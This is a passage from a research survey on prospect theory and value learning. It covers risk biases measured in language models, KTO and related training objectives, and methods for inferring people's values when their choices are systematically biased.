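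These agents had no loss aversion, no reference point and no probability weighting. They were protecting their future rewards, which ruin would have ended. Someone with few savings who refuses a favourable bet may be doing the same. An observer who didn't know about the savings could easily mistake the refusal for loss aversion.

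## Language models that acquire or are trained with human risk biases

The agents in the previous section follow prospect theory because their designers wrote its formulas into them. A language model may pick up human attitudes to risk without anyone intending it, because it learns to predict text that people wrote. Developers can also build parts of prospect theory into the training objective, or train a model directly on people's choices.

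A value learner could use a language model as its model of the human. Given a description of a person and a bet, the language model might predict the person's choice better than a noisy-rationality model does. But the value learner also has to separate what the person values from how they choose.

### Human-like choices in models from 2022 to 2025

Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, put sixteen questions from psychology experiments to twelve models released between 2022 and 2024, and collected 100 answers to each question from each model. One question has two scenarios, which they told the model to treat as completely separate. In the first, you are given $1,000 and choose between another $500 for certain and a 50% chance of another $1,000. In the second, you are given $2,000 and choose between losing $500 for certain and a 50% chance of losing $1,000. The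 final amounts are identical, but most people take the certain $500 in the first scenario and gamble in the second.

Three of the questions test parts of prospect theory. The table shows how often the largest models gave the same answer as most people.

| What the question tests | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curvature of the value function (the question above) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
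| Loss aversion | 0% | 66% | 88% | 0% |
| Probability weighting | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Three other questions concerned preferences, such as a dislike of unknown odds. Across all six preference questions, newer and larger models gave more human-like answers. Claude 2 mostly agreed with people on one question, the small Claude 3 Haiku on three and the large Claude 3 Opus on four. On ten questions about beliefs, such as the gambler's fallacy, newer and larger models gave more rational answers instead. Gemini 1.0 Pro got two right, Gemini 1.5 Flash five and Gemini 1.5 Pro all ten.

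Bini and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback (RLHF) may have made preferences more human-like, but they did not test this. Another possible explanation is that the questions come from famous papers, and a larger model may have memorized more of what those papers reported. When the researchers gave the models a summary of prospect theory and told them to avoid the mistakes it describes, rational answers to the three prospect-theory questions fell by about 29%.

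Payne (2025), in *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk*, wrote new scenarios to avoid the memory problem. Payne tested GPT-4o, o3, Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Claude Sonnet 4 with and without extended reasoning. In one scenario, the model is a coach with two minutes left in a championship game. It can choose half a point for certain, a 50% chance of one point, or a 25% chance of two points, so all three options have the same expected value. In the gain version, the game is tied. In the loss version, the team is 15 points behind, and the options prevent the other side from scoring.

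Payne scored the safe option 0, the middle option 1 and the riskiest 2, then subtracted the average score in the gain version from the average in the loss version. Prospect theory predicts a positive difference. Each model answered each version 25 times.

| Scenario | Difference, lowest to highest of the five models |
|---|---|
| Championship game | +1.40 to +1.84 |
| Border dispute | +0.24 to +0.64 |
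| Maritime crisis | +0.23 to +0.44 |
| Border dispute, in French | −0.16 to +0.45 |
| Trade route dispute | −0.36 to +0.08 |
| Business merger | −0.24 to +0.12 |
| Career change | −0.60 to −0.37 |

The results support a narrower claim than Payne's conclusion that military scenarios produce far larger framing effects than civilian ones. In the maritime crisis and the English border dispute, every model took more risk when it was losing, which did not happen in the merger. But the largest effect by far was in a civilian scenario, the championship game, and the effect was reversed in the career scenario.

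The championship result is also poor evidence for prospect theory. A coach who is 15 points down with two minutes left has a good reason to gamble, since half a point will not save the game. A coach who cared only about winning and had no loss aversion might well do the same. The two versions differ in the situation they describe as well as in their wording.

When Payne rewrote the problem in mathematical notation, the framing effect disappeared. GPT-4o and o3 called the options equivalent in 396 of 400 trials, and when they had to pick one, they always picked the certain option. In the reasoning that Payne prints, o3 assumes a linear value function, which makes indifference the only correct answer. The test therefore shows that the models could do the arithmetic, but not what risk attitude they would have if left to choose one.

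### Newer models and expected value

Models that reason at length before answering tend to choose between plain gambles much as an agent that maximises expected payoff would. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave 20 models and 360 people the same choices, built from three pairs of gambles. The choices of GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro correlated at 0.86 to 1 with those of such an agent. For leading models that answer directly, the correlation was below 0.5. Comparisons between versions of the same open models suggest that training in mathematical reasoning accounts for most of this gap.

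Neither group was much like people. The closest leading model, Claude Haiku 4.5, had a correlation of only 0.42 with the human choices. The models that answer directly were more sensitive than people to whether a choice was worded as a gain or a loss.

Payne found no consistent difference between reasoning models and other models. The disagreement with Ge and colleagues is probably due to the design of the options. Ge and colleagues used pairs in which one gamble had a higher expected value, whereas all of Payne's options had the same expected value, so models could not choose between them by calculating it.

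Giving language models more information does not reliably remove framing effects. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) tested models that answer directly, and let them read up to four cards with more details before choosing. Gain or loss wording still swayed the choice in 10 of the 18 combinations of model and card limit, and the effect was negligible in only two.

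The most recent tests show a move towards risk neutrality. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models a choice between a 50% chance of 20 tokens and a sure amount between 5 and 15 tokens. The sure amount that models treated as equal to the gamble was 7.57 for GPT-4.1, 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6, which they count as perfectly risk neutral on their scale. They think newer models increasingly solve such problems by calculating the expected value. Older models also came closer to neutrality when they wrote out their reasoning, which fits that explanation.

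The trend has exceptions. Claude Opus 5 was more cautious than the other leading models, and its answers depended more on how the researchers presented the choice. Higher stakes also made leading models more cautious. As the expected value of a gamble rose from $10 to $10 million, the share of that value that GPT-5.6 Sol would give up to avoid the risk rose from zero to about 8%, and the share that Claude Opus 5 would give up rose from about 5% to 15%. All the gambles had even odds, so the study cannot show whether current models overweight small probabilities.

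Researchers therefore can't use a current model as a stand-in for a person just by asking what it would choose, because it may correctly calculate something that most people don't calculate.

### How well prospect theory fits language models

Researchers have also fitted prospect theory to models' choices. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), prospect theory gave the best fit for eight of nine models. But the loss-aversion factor lambda was between 0.88 and 1.59, well below the standard human figure of 2.25. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports a lambda of about 1, meaning no loss aversion, for the reasoning versions of Qwen3.

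*Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) found less consistent results. Prospect theory could not acceptably describe the choices of two of the seven models tested, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B. Among the other five, lambda ranged from 0.01 to 4. GPT-5 Mini had the highest value, but it underweighted small probabilities, whereas people overweight them. The researchers had forbidden it to calculate expected values, so its usual behaviour may differ. The fitted parameters also changed when they replaced numerical probabilities with phrases such as "somewhat unlikely".

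Fitted parameters can mislead even when the fit is good. Ge and colleagues fitted two versions of prospect theory to the same human choices. The versions differed mainly in how they handled randomness and losses, and they fitted about equally well. One gave the value function an exponent of 0.04, which implies extreme risk aversion, and the other gave 0.87, which is close to the 1992 estimate. A value learner would draw very different conclusions about the same people depending on which exponent it used.

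### Kahneman-Tversky Optimization

Prospect theory has also influenced how developers train language models. RLHF normally needs people to compare two responses. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu et al., 2024) introduced Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which only needs a label marking each response as desirable or undesirable.

KTO compares the model in training, π, with a frozen copy of it, π_ref. The implied reward of a response y to a prompt x is

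r = log [ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ]

A positive r means that training has made the response more likely. The reference point z₀ is the average of r over the responses that the model in training would give. (This average is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the model has moved from the copy.) The value of a response is then

v = λ_D · σ(β(r − z₀)) if the response is desirable

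v = λ_U · σ(β(z₀ − r)) if it is undesirable

where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The loss is the average of λ_D − v over desirable responses and λ_U − v over undesirable ones. Minimising it makes desirable responses more likely and undesirable ones less likely.

The S-curve serves as the value function, since it flattens out in both directions from the reference point. With the default settings of β = 0.1 and λ_D = 1, a desirable response at the reference point has a value of 0.50. Raising r by 10, 20 or 30 increases this to 0.73, 0.88 or 0.95 respectively. Responses near the reference point therefore affect training the most. Those far on the wrong side have little effect, which helps if they are mislabelled but hurts if they are merely hard to learn.

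KTO uses the shape of the value function but does not infer anyone's attitude to risk. Its "gains" and "losses" are changes in the probability of a piece of text, not outcomes for the person who labelled it. Developers choose β, λ_D and λ_U by hand. The two λ values are equal by default, so there is no loss aversion. The method leaves out probability weighting because people never see the full range of responses a model could give.

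The experiments confirm that the best settings need not match the human ones. Ethayarajh and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with several versions of the loss and tested it on reasoning problems from BIG-Bench Hard. Standard KTO scored 52.6. The score fell to 6.1 when they replaced the S-curve with a straight line, to 49.0 when they removed the reference point, and to 30.5 when they gave undesirable responses twice the weight of desirable ones, which is close to human loss aversion.

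KTO has performed well as a training method. The same model scored 53.5 on grade-school maths problems when trained with KTO and 40.0 when trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular method that learns from comparisons. Other researchers have since adapted KTO to train image generators, in *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility* (2024), and to improve factual accuracy, in *MR-Align* (2025).

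One of the paper's theorems implies that a learner cannot infer from comparisons alone how a person values responses in prospect theory's sense, even if it knows the shape of the value function. Adding the same amount to the reward of every possible response to a prompt does not change the comparisons that the Bradley-Terry model predicts, because the model uses only differences in reward. But if the reference point stays fixed, responses that counted as losses may now count as gains.

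### Probability weighting in online training

*Humanline* (Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh, 2025) restores the probability weighting that KTO left out. The work is motivated by a trade-off between online and offline training. Online methods keep sampling new responses from the model as it trains, while offline methods use a fixed collection of responses. Online training usually produces better models, but it is slower and costs more.

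Their explanation is that people misjudge what a model is likely to produce, overestimating extreme responses and underestimating typical ones. Fresh samples from the model match these distorted expectations more closely than old data does. They also prove that clipping, which many online methods use to keep training stable, is a special case of sampling according to prospect theory's weighting curve.

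The humanline method makes two changes to an existing objective such as KTO or DPO. It regularly replaces the reference model with a recent version of the model being trained. It also limits the ratio between the two models' probabilities for each token (a word or part of a word) before calculating the loss. In the main experiments, the allowed range was 0.22 to 4.48.

Liu and colleagues tested this on Llama 3 8B. Models trained online won 1.3 to 1.6 times as many comparisons against a stronger model as those trained offline in the ordinary way. The humanline changes closed this gap, and for one objective, offline training with these changes ran more than six times as fast as online training. The offline data still had to be good, and training on responses to which the original model assigned very low probability gave much worse results.

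The results support the method more strongly than the psychological theory behind it. Most of the improvement came from updating the reference model, and the rest came from the clipping that represents probability weighting. The method also worked on maths problems where a program checks the answers, even though human perception of probability doesn't affect whether those answers are correct. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed the weighting curve has the same shape for text as for money. They consider it intractable to measure how people perceive probabilities over so many possible outputs.

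### Centaur

Developers can model human choice by training a language model on people's choices. In *Centaur* (2024, published in *Nature* in 2025), Binz, Akata and colleagues assembled Psych-101, a dataset that describes 160 psychology experiments in words and contains more than 10 million choices by more than 60,000 people. They then trained an existing language model, Llama 3.1 70B, to predict each choice from the text before it.

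Centaur predicted the choices of people outside its training data better than existing cognitive models did. It also predicted choices well when familiar tasks had a new cover story or a changed structure. By this measure, a general model trained on enough behaviour can outperform theories that psychologists designed for particular tasks.

*Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur, despite its accuracy, models behaviour but not cognition, because it proposes no mechanism for how people make choices. According to the paper, Centaur would probably fit any data with enough statistical regularity, whether or not the data came from people.

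The criticism matters more for value learning than for forecasting. Centaur predicts a person's policy without dividing it into the reward function and planner described in the first section. Its simulated choices would therefore give a value learner more data of the kind it already has.

### How rational language models expect people to be

A language model can choose rationally and still correctly predict that people will not. Ryan Liu, Jiayi Geng and colleagues tested such predictions in *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (2024). They asked models including GPT-4o, Llama 3 70B and Claude 3 Opus to predict or simulate people's choices between gambles, and compared the answers with a large dataset of real choices. The predictions followed expected value more closely than people's actual choices did.

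The same study found that people make a similar mistake about one another. When models and people used someone's decisions to infer what that person wanted, their inferences were highly correlated. A value learner's conclusions could therefore look sensible to human reviewers even if they rest on the wrong model of how people choose.

In a newer study, Mikaelson and colleagues asked nine models to choose between a sure number of tokens and a gamble, first for themselves and then for a human, by estimating what that person would prefer. Five models were more cautious when choosing for the human. The table shows the sure number of tokens that these models treated as equal to a gamble with equal chances of a larger or smaller amount.

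| Model | For itself | For a human |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.50 | 8.34 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.44 | 9.58 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 9.10 |

The other four, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5, made no meaningful distinction. So some current models apply the general rule that people dislike risk, while others still treat people as maximising expected value. The study did not compare the answers with real people's choices in the same task, so it can't show whether the five models adjusted by the right amount.

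A system that serves individuals needs to capture how much people's risk preferences vary, as well as their average. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) ran 100 copies of Llama 3.3 70B through a foraging task with a risk of predators. The copies' average risk preference was 0.65, fairly close to the human participants' 0.74, but their preferences varied only about half as much as the humans' did. An assistant that modelled its users this way would underestimate how much two of them can differ, as the diners Nate and Kate did over the fashionable restaurant.

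## The view that value learning must model human irrationality

Value learners usually assume noisy rationality, under which people's errors are random. Some researchers reject this assumption because people's errors follow patterns, and they argue that a value learner must model those patterns.

### Why systematic errors do not average out

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell proposes machines whose only objective is to satisfy human preferences. The machines start out uncertain about those preferences, and their ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour. If such a machine misinterprets behaviour, observing more behaviour of the same kind will not correct the error.

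Random errors do little harm here. Suppose a person would ideally pay $10 for insurance but is careless, so each payment is about $5 too high or too low. The average of 100 payments will usually be within a dollar of $10. But if the person also consistently pays $15 too much, the average settles near $25, and each further payment makes the learner more confident in the wrong figure.

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, give the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A learner that treats errors as noise will infer that the person values smoking more than not smoking. It will also correctly predict that the person will smoke tomorrow, so its predictive accuracy won't reveal that it is wrong about what the person wants. In slides for the paper, Evans and colleagues list prospect theory among the sources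 of systematic error, along with impatience, forgetting and limited computing power.

### An insurance example

Probability weighting can mislead a learner in the same way. Suppose a person who fits the 1992 parameters has a 1% chance of losing $1,000 and can pay to remove the risk. The expected loss is $10.

1. The weighting function for losses gives the 1% chance a weight of 0.0397.
2. The risk therefore has a value of −0.0397 × 2.25 × 1,000^0.88, or about −39.
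3. A certain payment of $25.50 has the same value, so that is the most the person will pay.

The person pays more than $10 because they weigh a 1% chance as if it were almost 4%. Loss aversion does not affect this result, because the factor of 2.25 multiplies both the payment and the possible loss.

Suppose a learner assumes that a person maximizes expected utility, and treats small payments as linear, so that paying $20 is twice as bad as paying $10. If the person pays $25.50 to remove a 1% chance of losing $1,000, the learner infers that the loss is 100 times as bad as the payment, or as bad as losing $2,550. It then predicts that the person would pay $1,275 to remove a 50% chance of the same loss. The person would actually pay about $408, because they give a 50% chance a weight of only 0.454. An assistant that relied on this inference might spend $1,275 of the person's money to remove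 a 50% chance of losing $1,000.

Real answers show the same effect, but less consistently. Tversky and Kahneman found that their median student treated a 1% chance of losing $400 as equivalent to a certain loss of $14. By the reasoning above, the learner would value the loss at $1,400 and expect the student to pay $1,386 to remove a 99% chance of it, but the median answer for a 99% chance was $380. For a 1% chance of losing $200, the median was only $3, which implies a much smaller distortion.

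The effect also appears outside the laboratory. Barseghyan, Molinari and colleagues (2013), in *The Nature of Risk Preferences*, studied the deductibles (the part of a claim that the customer pays) that 4,170 American households chose for car and home insurance. The households chose as if a 2% chance of a claim were 8%, a 5% chance were 11% and a 10% chance were 16%. The 1992 curve for losses gives similar weights of 6%, 11% and 17%, although Barseghyan and colleagues consider the overall shape of their curve inconsistent with the standard weighting functions. They also cannot tell whether the households gave small probabilities too much weight or overestimated the chance of a claim. Either way, a learner that assumed accurate beliefs and expected utility would overestimate how much the households minded losses.

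A learner would do better with a more flexible utility function, in which each extra dollar of loss can count for more or less than the one before. It could then fit what the person would pay to avoid a $1,000 loss at every probability, but the fitted curve would be wrong for other losses. It predicts a payment of about $15 to remove a 1% chance of losing $400, when the person in the example would pay about $10. The learner has still mistaken a fact about how the person handles probabilities for a fact about how they value money.

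### Inferring preferences from a walk to lunch

Evans and colleagues built a learner that allows for several possible causes of a mistake. They modelled two departures from optimal choice: false beliefs about the world, and hyperbolic discounting, a form of impatience that makes people change their minds as a reward gets closer.

In the simplest version of hyperbolic discounting, a reward d days away counts for 1/(1 + d) of its full value. A person offered $100 now or $110 tomorrow compares 100 with 55 and takes the $100. If both dates are 30 days later, the values are 3.23 and 3.44, so the person prefers to wait for the $110. On the 30th day, the person switches and takes the $100.

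People differ in whether they expect their priorities to change. Evans and colleagues call an agent Naive if it assumes that its future self will share its present priorities, and Sophisticated if it knows that they will change.

In the example, an agent walks through a small town to find lunch. The town has a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut store. Each restaurant gives one reward on arrival and another a step later, so a donut can be tempting at first and disappointing afterwards. Suppose, for illustration, that a donut is worth 10 on arrival and −4 a step later, while the café is worth 4 and then 16. With the discount factor above and delay now counted in steps, an agent six steps from the donut store and nine from the café values them at 0.9 and 1.9, so it sets off for the café. At the door of the donut store, with the café three steps away, the values are 8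 and 4.2.

Alice, a Naive agent, takes the shortest route to the café, passes a donut store and goes in. Her walk makes little sense as a plan to get a donut, since the store's other branch was closer to where she started. Beth, a Sophisticated agent with similar preferences, takes a longer route to avoid the donut store and reaches the café.

The learner infers what caused a walk by considering many possible agents. Each agent has its own utilities for the restaurants, beliefs about which ones are open, discount rate, amount of random error and type (Naive, Sophisticated or non-discounting). The learner calculates how likely each agent would be to take the observed walk, then uses Bayes' rule to work out which agents are most probable.

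Evans and colleagues wrote the agents as short programs. To choose an action, an agent forecasts its later choices by running the same choice procedure again. Adding a new bias means changing a line or two of the program, and general-purpose software then performs the inference.

From Alice's walk, the learner concludes that she is either very error-prone or Naive. If she is Naive, she must value the café more than the donut store, because she set out for it, but not by enough to resist the donuts. If the noodle shop on Beth's route is closed, she may instead have been heading there without knowing it was closed, and settled for the café.

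The contrast with the usual assumption was clearest when one agent took three walks, eating at the donut store twice and at the café once. A learner that ignores hyperbolic discounting concludes that the agent prefers donuts and treats the café visit as a random error. The learner that allowed for it gave a 59% probability that the agent prefers the café. This probability was higher when the learner started out expecting fewer random errors.

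### Comparing the learner with human judges

The agents in these examples are invented, so they have no real preferences to check the answers against. Evans and colleagues assumed that people are good at reading one another's motives in familiar situations, so they asked people to interpret the same walks instead.

In the first experiment, 120 people knew that the agent had accurate beliefs and had previously gone to the café. Of the explanations for walks like Alice's and Beth's, they rated highest those in which the agent gave in to temptation or avoided it. In the second, 71 people had no background information and wrote their own explanations. Their three most plausible kinds of explanation matched the learner's, with false beliefs and simple preferences ahead of temptation. In the third, 50 people saw the three walks, and 54% of their judgements favoured the café as the agent's real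 preference.

The first two experiments show that people readily attribute mistakes to temptation and ignorance. The third is weaker evidence, because an even split falls within its 7-point margin of error. It still shows that people did not simply assume that the most frequent choice was the preferred one.

Agreement with human judges is also a limited standard, since people tend to overestimate how rationally others choose (see the previous section). Evans and colleagues named finding a better standard as a priority for later work.

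*More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) develops the part of the model that deals with false beliefs. For example, people may search for a misplaced phone in odd places because they have forgotten where they last used it. In the paper's model, a person's memories of past observations change over time, and the person draws the correct conclusions from these faulty memories and acts on them. An observer tracks many guesses about how fast the person forgets and what they now believe, and keeps those that best explain each new action.

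Zhu and colleagues tested this on simulated agents that had to remember an object and then turn left or right at the end of a corridor. The observer recovered the rate of forgetting from fewer than 100 steps. An assistant can use that information to decide whether a reminder is enough or the person needs to be told what to do. But the observer was given the agents' goals, so the study shows how to infer beliefs when values are known.

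### Simulating many biases

*Human irrationality*, by Lawrence Chan, Andrew Critch and Anca Dragan, measures how much a learner gains from the right model of the human and loses from a wrong one. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) had earlier reported mixed results in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming*. They trained a neural network to learn how people plan, but its approximations lost more accuracy than the better model gained. Chan and colleagues therefore started with problems small enough to solve exactly.

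They used simulated people because nobody can observe a real person's reward function to check the learner's answer. Asking people what they value would not solve the problem, since biases might affect what they report. Each simulated person has one of these biases, built into the Bellman equation as the first section described:

| Bias | What changes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy rationality | Choice of the best action | Better actions are more likely but not certain |
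| Illusion of control | Probabilities, raised to a power n and rescaled | Above n = 1, likely outcomes seem even more likely |
| Optimism or pessimism | Probabilities, shifted by the value of the outcome | Good or bad outcomes seem more likely |
| Prospect bias | Size of rewards | Large rewards shrink and losses count for more or less |
| Extremal | Sum of rewards over time | The best moment matters more than the total |
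| Myopic discount | Discount factor | Later rewards count for less |
| Myopic planning | Number of steps ahead | Rewards beyond a fixed horizon count for nothing |
| Hyperbolic discounting | Shape of discounting | Near rewards lose value faster than distant ones |

The main experiment used 20 randomly generated decision problems, each with 10 states and two actions per state. Three states carried rewards, and each reward could take four values, which gave 64 possible reward functions. The learner observed the simulated person for 3, 15 or 30 steps and calculated the probability of each reward function.

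Chan and colleagues scored the learner by its log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the true reward function. A learner that is certain of the truth scores 0. One that gives all 64 reward functions the same probability scores ln 64, or 4.16. If the learner becomes confident in the wrong answer and gives the true one a probability of 0.1%, it scores 6.9, so observing someone can leave a learner with a worse score than it had before.

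### What happens when the model is wrong

When the learner assumed noisy rationality but the person had a different bias, it could infer the person's values badly. The damage was much larger than the differences between correctly modelled biases. In some cases the learner would have done better to keep its initial beliefs and ignore the person's behaviour.

A second environment, a frozen lake drawn as a 5-by-5 grid, shows how this comes about. The lake has holes that carry a penalty of 10 and two squares that each carry a reward of up to 4. The person moves in the intended direction 80% of the time and otherwise slips to one side. Suppose one reward is small and nearby while the other is large but far away. A person who plans only four steps ahead goes to the small reward because the large one is beyond their planning horizon. A learner that assumes noisy rationality models the person as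 having considered both, so it infers that the large reward can't be worth much more than the small one.

The noisily rational learner in these comparisons assumed a fixed level of rationality (β = 10 in the random problems). If it could have lowered β when the person's behaviour looked odd, it might have been less confident in its mistakes, but it still would not have inferred that the person couldn't see the larger reward.

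Chan and colleagues also tested models of the person that were only approximately right. A learner that knew the type of bias but not its strength often did much better than one that assumed noisy rationality. A learner also did better when it knew that the person was short-sighted but confused a low discount factor with a short planning horizon. A later section covers subsequent theoretical work on how much error in the human model a learner can tolerate.

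In the talk *Optimized Misalignment*, Dragan said noisy rationality "can be useful, but nonetheless, it's wrong", and concluded that better models of people are likely to lead to better reward models.

Another response is to allow for consistent habits without specifying which bias causes them. A noisy-rationality model assumes that a person's errors are independent of one another. If someone always passes obstacles on the left, for example, the model may keep predicting left and right with equal probability. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) instead assigns probabilities to a range of possible policies and updates them as the person acts, so several passes on the left make another one more likely. The resulting model predicted people's behaviour and cooperated with them about as well as models trained to imitate people, with far less data. These tests covered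 only prediction and cooperation, so they do not show that the method identifies values.

Ignoring human biases is known to cause problems in cooperation. According to *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025), agents that learn by playing against copies of themselves do badly when they work with people, especially in cooperative tasks.

### Why biased behaviour can reveal more

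When the learner had a correct model of the person, it often learned better from a biased person than from a perfectly rational one, contrary to what Chan and colleagues expected. This was true for at least one setting of every bias except prospect bias. After 30 steps, the best result came from strong optimism, followed by the illusion of control with n = 0.1 and noisy rationality with β = 10.

A rational person may do the same thing whatever their values are. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1, 2 or 3 and the other gives nothing. A rational person always takes the first action, so an observer never learns the size of the reward. A noisily rational person with β = 1 takes it 73%, 88% or 95% of the time, so an observer who sees enough choices can tell which reward it gives.

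Chan and colleagues prove that this difference can be arbitrarily large. In some problems, an observer can learn nothing about the reward from rational behaviour but everything about it from noisily rational behaviour. The proof assumes that the observer knows the person's policy exactly, which in practice would take unlimited data. The observer must also know β, which can't be inferred from choices alone.

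On the frozen lake, a rational person detours around a hole to reach the larger reward whether the smaller one is worth 1 or 0. A person who plans only five steps ahead goes for the smaller reward if it is worth anything, so an observer can tell from their route whether it has value.

The third environment was a driving simulator in which a car had to merge into a lane between two slower cars. The learner knew how many steps ahead the driver planned and had to work out which of four weights the driver gave to keeping up speed.

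| Planning horizon | Log loss (1.386 means nothing learned) |
|---|---|
| 3 steps | 0.690 |
| 5 steps | 0.824 |
| 7 steps | 1.383 |

Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged between the two cars whatever weight they gave to speed, so the learner found out almost nothing. Drivers with shorter horizons went off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed. The learner gained less from this than the large difference in scores may suggest. A learner that could only divide the four weights into two pairs would have a loss of about 0.690, and one that could only separate one weight from the other three would have a loss of 0.824.

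Chan and colleagues repeated the driving test with a practical algorithm that looks for a single best-fitting reward function. The match between the inferred and true weights, where 1 is perfect, fell from 0.999 with the shortest horizon to 0.350 with the longest. They started the search at the true weights, so the test shows whether the algorithm stays near them, not whether it can find them.

A robot can learn more from a biased person than from a rational one only if it has a precise model of the bias. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this, and suggest that people might even learn to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task to a robot. If the model is only roughly right, the realistic benefit is avoiding the large errors that come from assuming the person is noisily rational.

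### The exception for loss aversion

Prospect bias was the only bias that never made a person more informative than a rational one. The simulated person values a reward r as

f(r) = log(1 + r) for gains

f(r) = −c · log(1 + |r|) for losses

where c measures loss aversion. One possible reason for the result is that the logarithm makes different rewards look more alike. A reward of 4 is four times as large as a reward of 1, but after the transformation it is only 2.3 times as large. People with different reward functions may therefore behave more similarly, which gives the learner less to work with. Loss aversion also had little to act on in the frozen lake, where the holes were the only source of loss.

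The result compares a correctly modelled loss-averse person with a rational one, so it does not mean that a learner can safely ignore loss aversion in someone who has it.

This version of prospect theory is also incomplete, because it has no probability weighting. The formula for the illusion of control is closer to probability weighting because, despite its name, it makes unlikely outcomes seem more likely when n is below 1. At n = 0.69, it turns a 1% chance into about 4%, which is almost exactly the weight in the insurance example. The setting that proved so informative, n = 0.1, is far more extreme and turns 1% into 39%. The study therefore does not show how much a person with realistic probability weighting would reveal. Real people also have several biases at once, but each simulated person had only one, so the study does not show what happens when probability weighting and loss aversion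 occur together.

### Biased comparisons in RLHF

The same argument applies to RLHF. In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues use the example of Linda, a former philosophy student who cares about social justice. Most people say Linda is more likely to be both a bank teller and an active feminist than to be a bank teller, which is impossible.

Suppose three out of four people prefer the biased answer to such a question. The Bradley-Terry model then gives that answer a reward ln(3)/β, or about 1.1/β, higher than the other answer's. Changing β changes the size of the gap but not which answer ranks higher, and asking more people only confirms that ranking.

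Horter and colleagues let β vary from one comparison to the next. A language model estimates the probability that the preferred response reflects a cognitive bias. If that probability is high, β falls towards zero and the comparison has little effect on the reward model. If someone gives an unbiased answer to a question that misleads most people, the comparison keeps its full weight.

The method was tested on about 29,000 multiple-choice cases covering 29 biases. The human labels were simulated, with the biased answer preferred three times as often as the correct one. The model gave the correct answer 42.4% of the time before training and about 1.7% of the time after training with a fixed or random β. After training with a β that depended on the comparison, it was correct 67.6% of the time.

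The method's success depended on how well the judging model recognised the bias. For the 21 biases it identified with more than 85% accuracy, the method raised the share of correct answers by over 80 percentage points compared with ordinary training. For the four it identified less than 55% of the time, the gain was at most one point.

This approach discards biased choices, while Evans and colleagues and Chan and colleagues try to learn from them. It also needs someone to say which choices are biased. Horter and colleagues used questions with known or designated best answers to choose the method's settings, and a small set of labelled examples to correct the judging model. The rules of probability determine the correct answer to the Linda question, but not how much a person should pay to remove a 1% chance of losing $1,000.

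## Inferring values and risk attitudes together

The strength of a particular person's risk biases isn't known in advance, so a value learner that allows for these biases has to estimate the person's attitude to risk from the same choices it uses to estimate their values.

### The joint estimation problem

Suppose each action can lead to several outcomes, and a list of features φ(o) describes each outcome o, such as how much progress a robot made and how close it came to a pedestrian. A list of weights θ says how much each feature matters. The reward of an outcome is θ · φ(o), which multiplies each feature by its weight and adds the results. Tung and colleagues put this reward into cumulative prospect theory:

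V(A) = Σᵢ πᵢ · v(θ · φ(oᵢ) − R)

Here R is the reference point, v is the value function and πᵢ is the decision weight of outcome i. The probability that the person prefers action A to action B is then σ(β(V(A) − V(B))), where σ is the logistic function. The learner looks for the values of these unknowns that make the observed choices most likely:

- the reward weights θ;
- the reference point R;
- the loss-aversion factor λ, and the exponents a and b that curve the value function for gains and losses;
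- the weighting parameters γ and δ;
- the rationality coefficient β.

With five features there are twelve numbers to estimate. A learner that assumed expected utility would need only the reward weights and β.

As with noisy rationality, the learner cannot separate the scale of the rewards from β using choices alone, so it has to fix one of them. If the exponents a and b differ, λ also depends on the units. With exponents of 0.88 for gains and 0.80 for losses, a person whose λ is 2.25 when amounts are measured in dollars has a λ of about 3.25 when they are measured in cents. An estimate of loss aversion is therefore hard to interpret without its units and exponents.

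### Which choices tell the parameters apart

A single choice cannot distinguish a curved value function from probability weighting. The table shows the sure amount that each of three imaginary people would find as good as each gamble. The first person has the 1992 parameters for gains. The second has a more curved value function, with an exponent of 0.70, and uses the true probabilities. The third values each dollar equally but distorts probabilities more, with γ = 0.53.

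| Gamble | 1992 parameters | Curvature only | Weighting only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of $100, otherwise nothing | $37 | $37 | $37 |
| 5% chance of $100, otherwise nothing | $10 | $1 | $15 |
| 95% chance of $100, otherwise nothing | $77 | $93 | $71 |
| Even chance of $100 or $50 | $71 | $74 | $69 |

All three give the same answer for the first gamble, but their answers differ when the probability changes. Tversky and Kahneman's students typically valued the 5% chance above its expected value and the 95% chance below it, which curvature alone cannot explain.

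Gambles with a single prize are still not enough. The sure amount that matches a chance p of $100 is 100 · w(p)^(1/a). If the learner makes no assumption about the shape of the weighting function w, it can offset any change in the exponent a by changing w. A gamble with two prizes, like the last one in the table, removes this ambiguity, but the three answers differ by only a few dollars. People's answers to the same question vary by more than that, so the learner would need many such questions.

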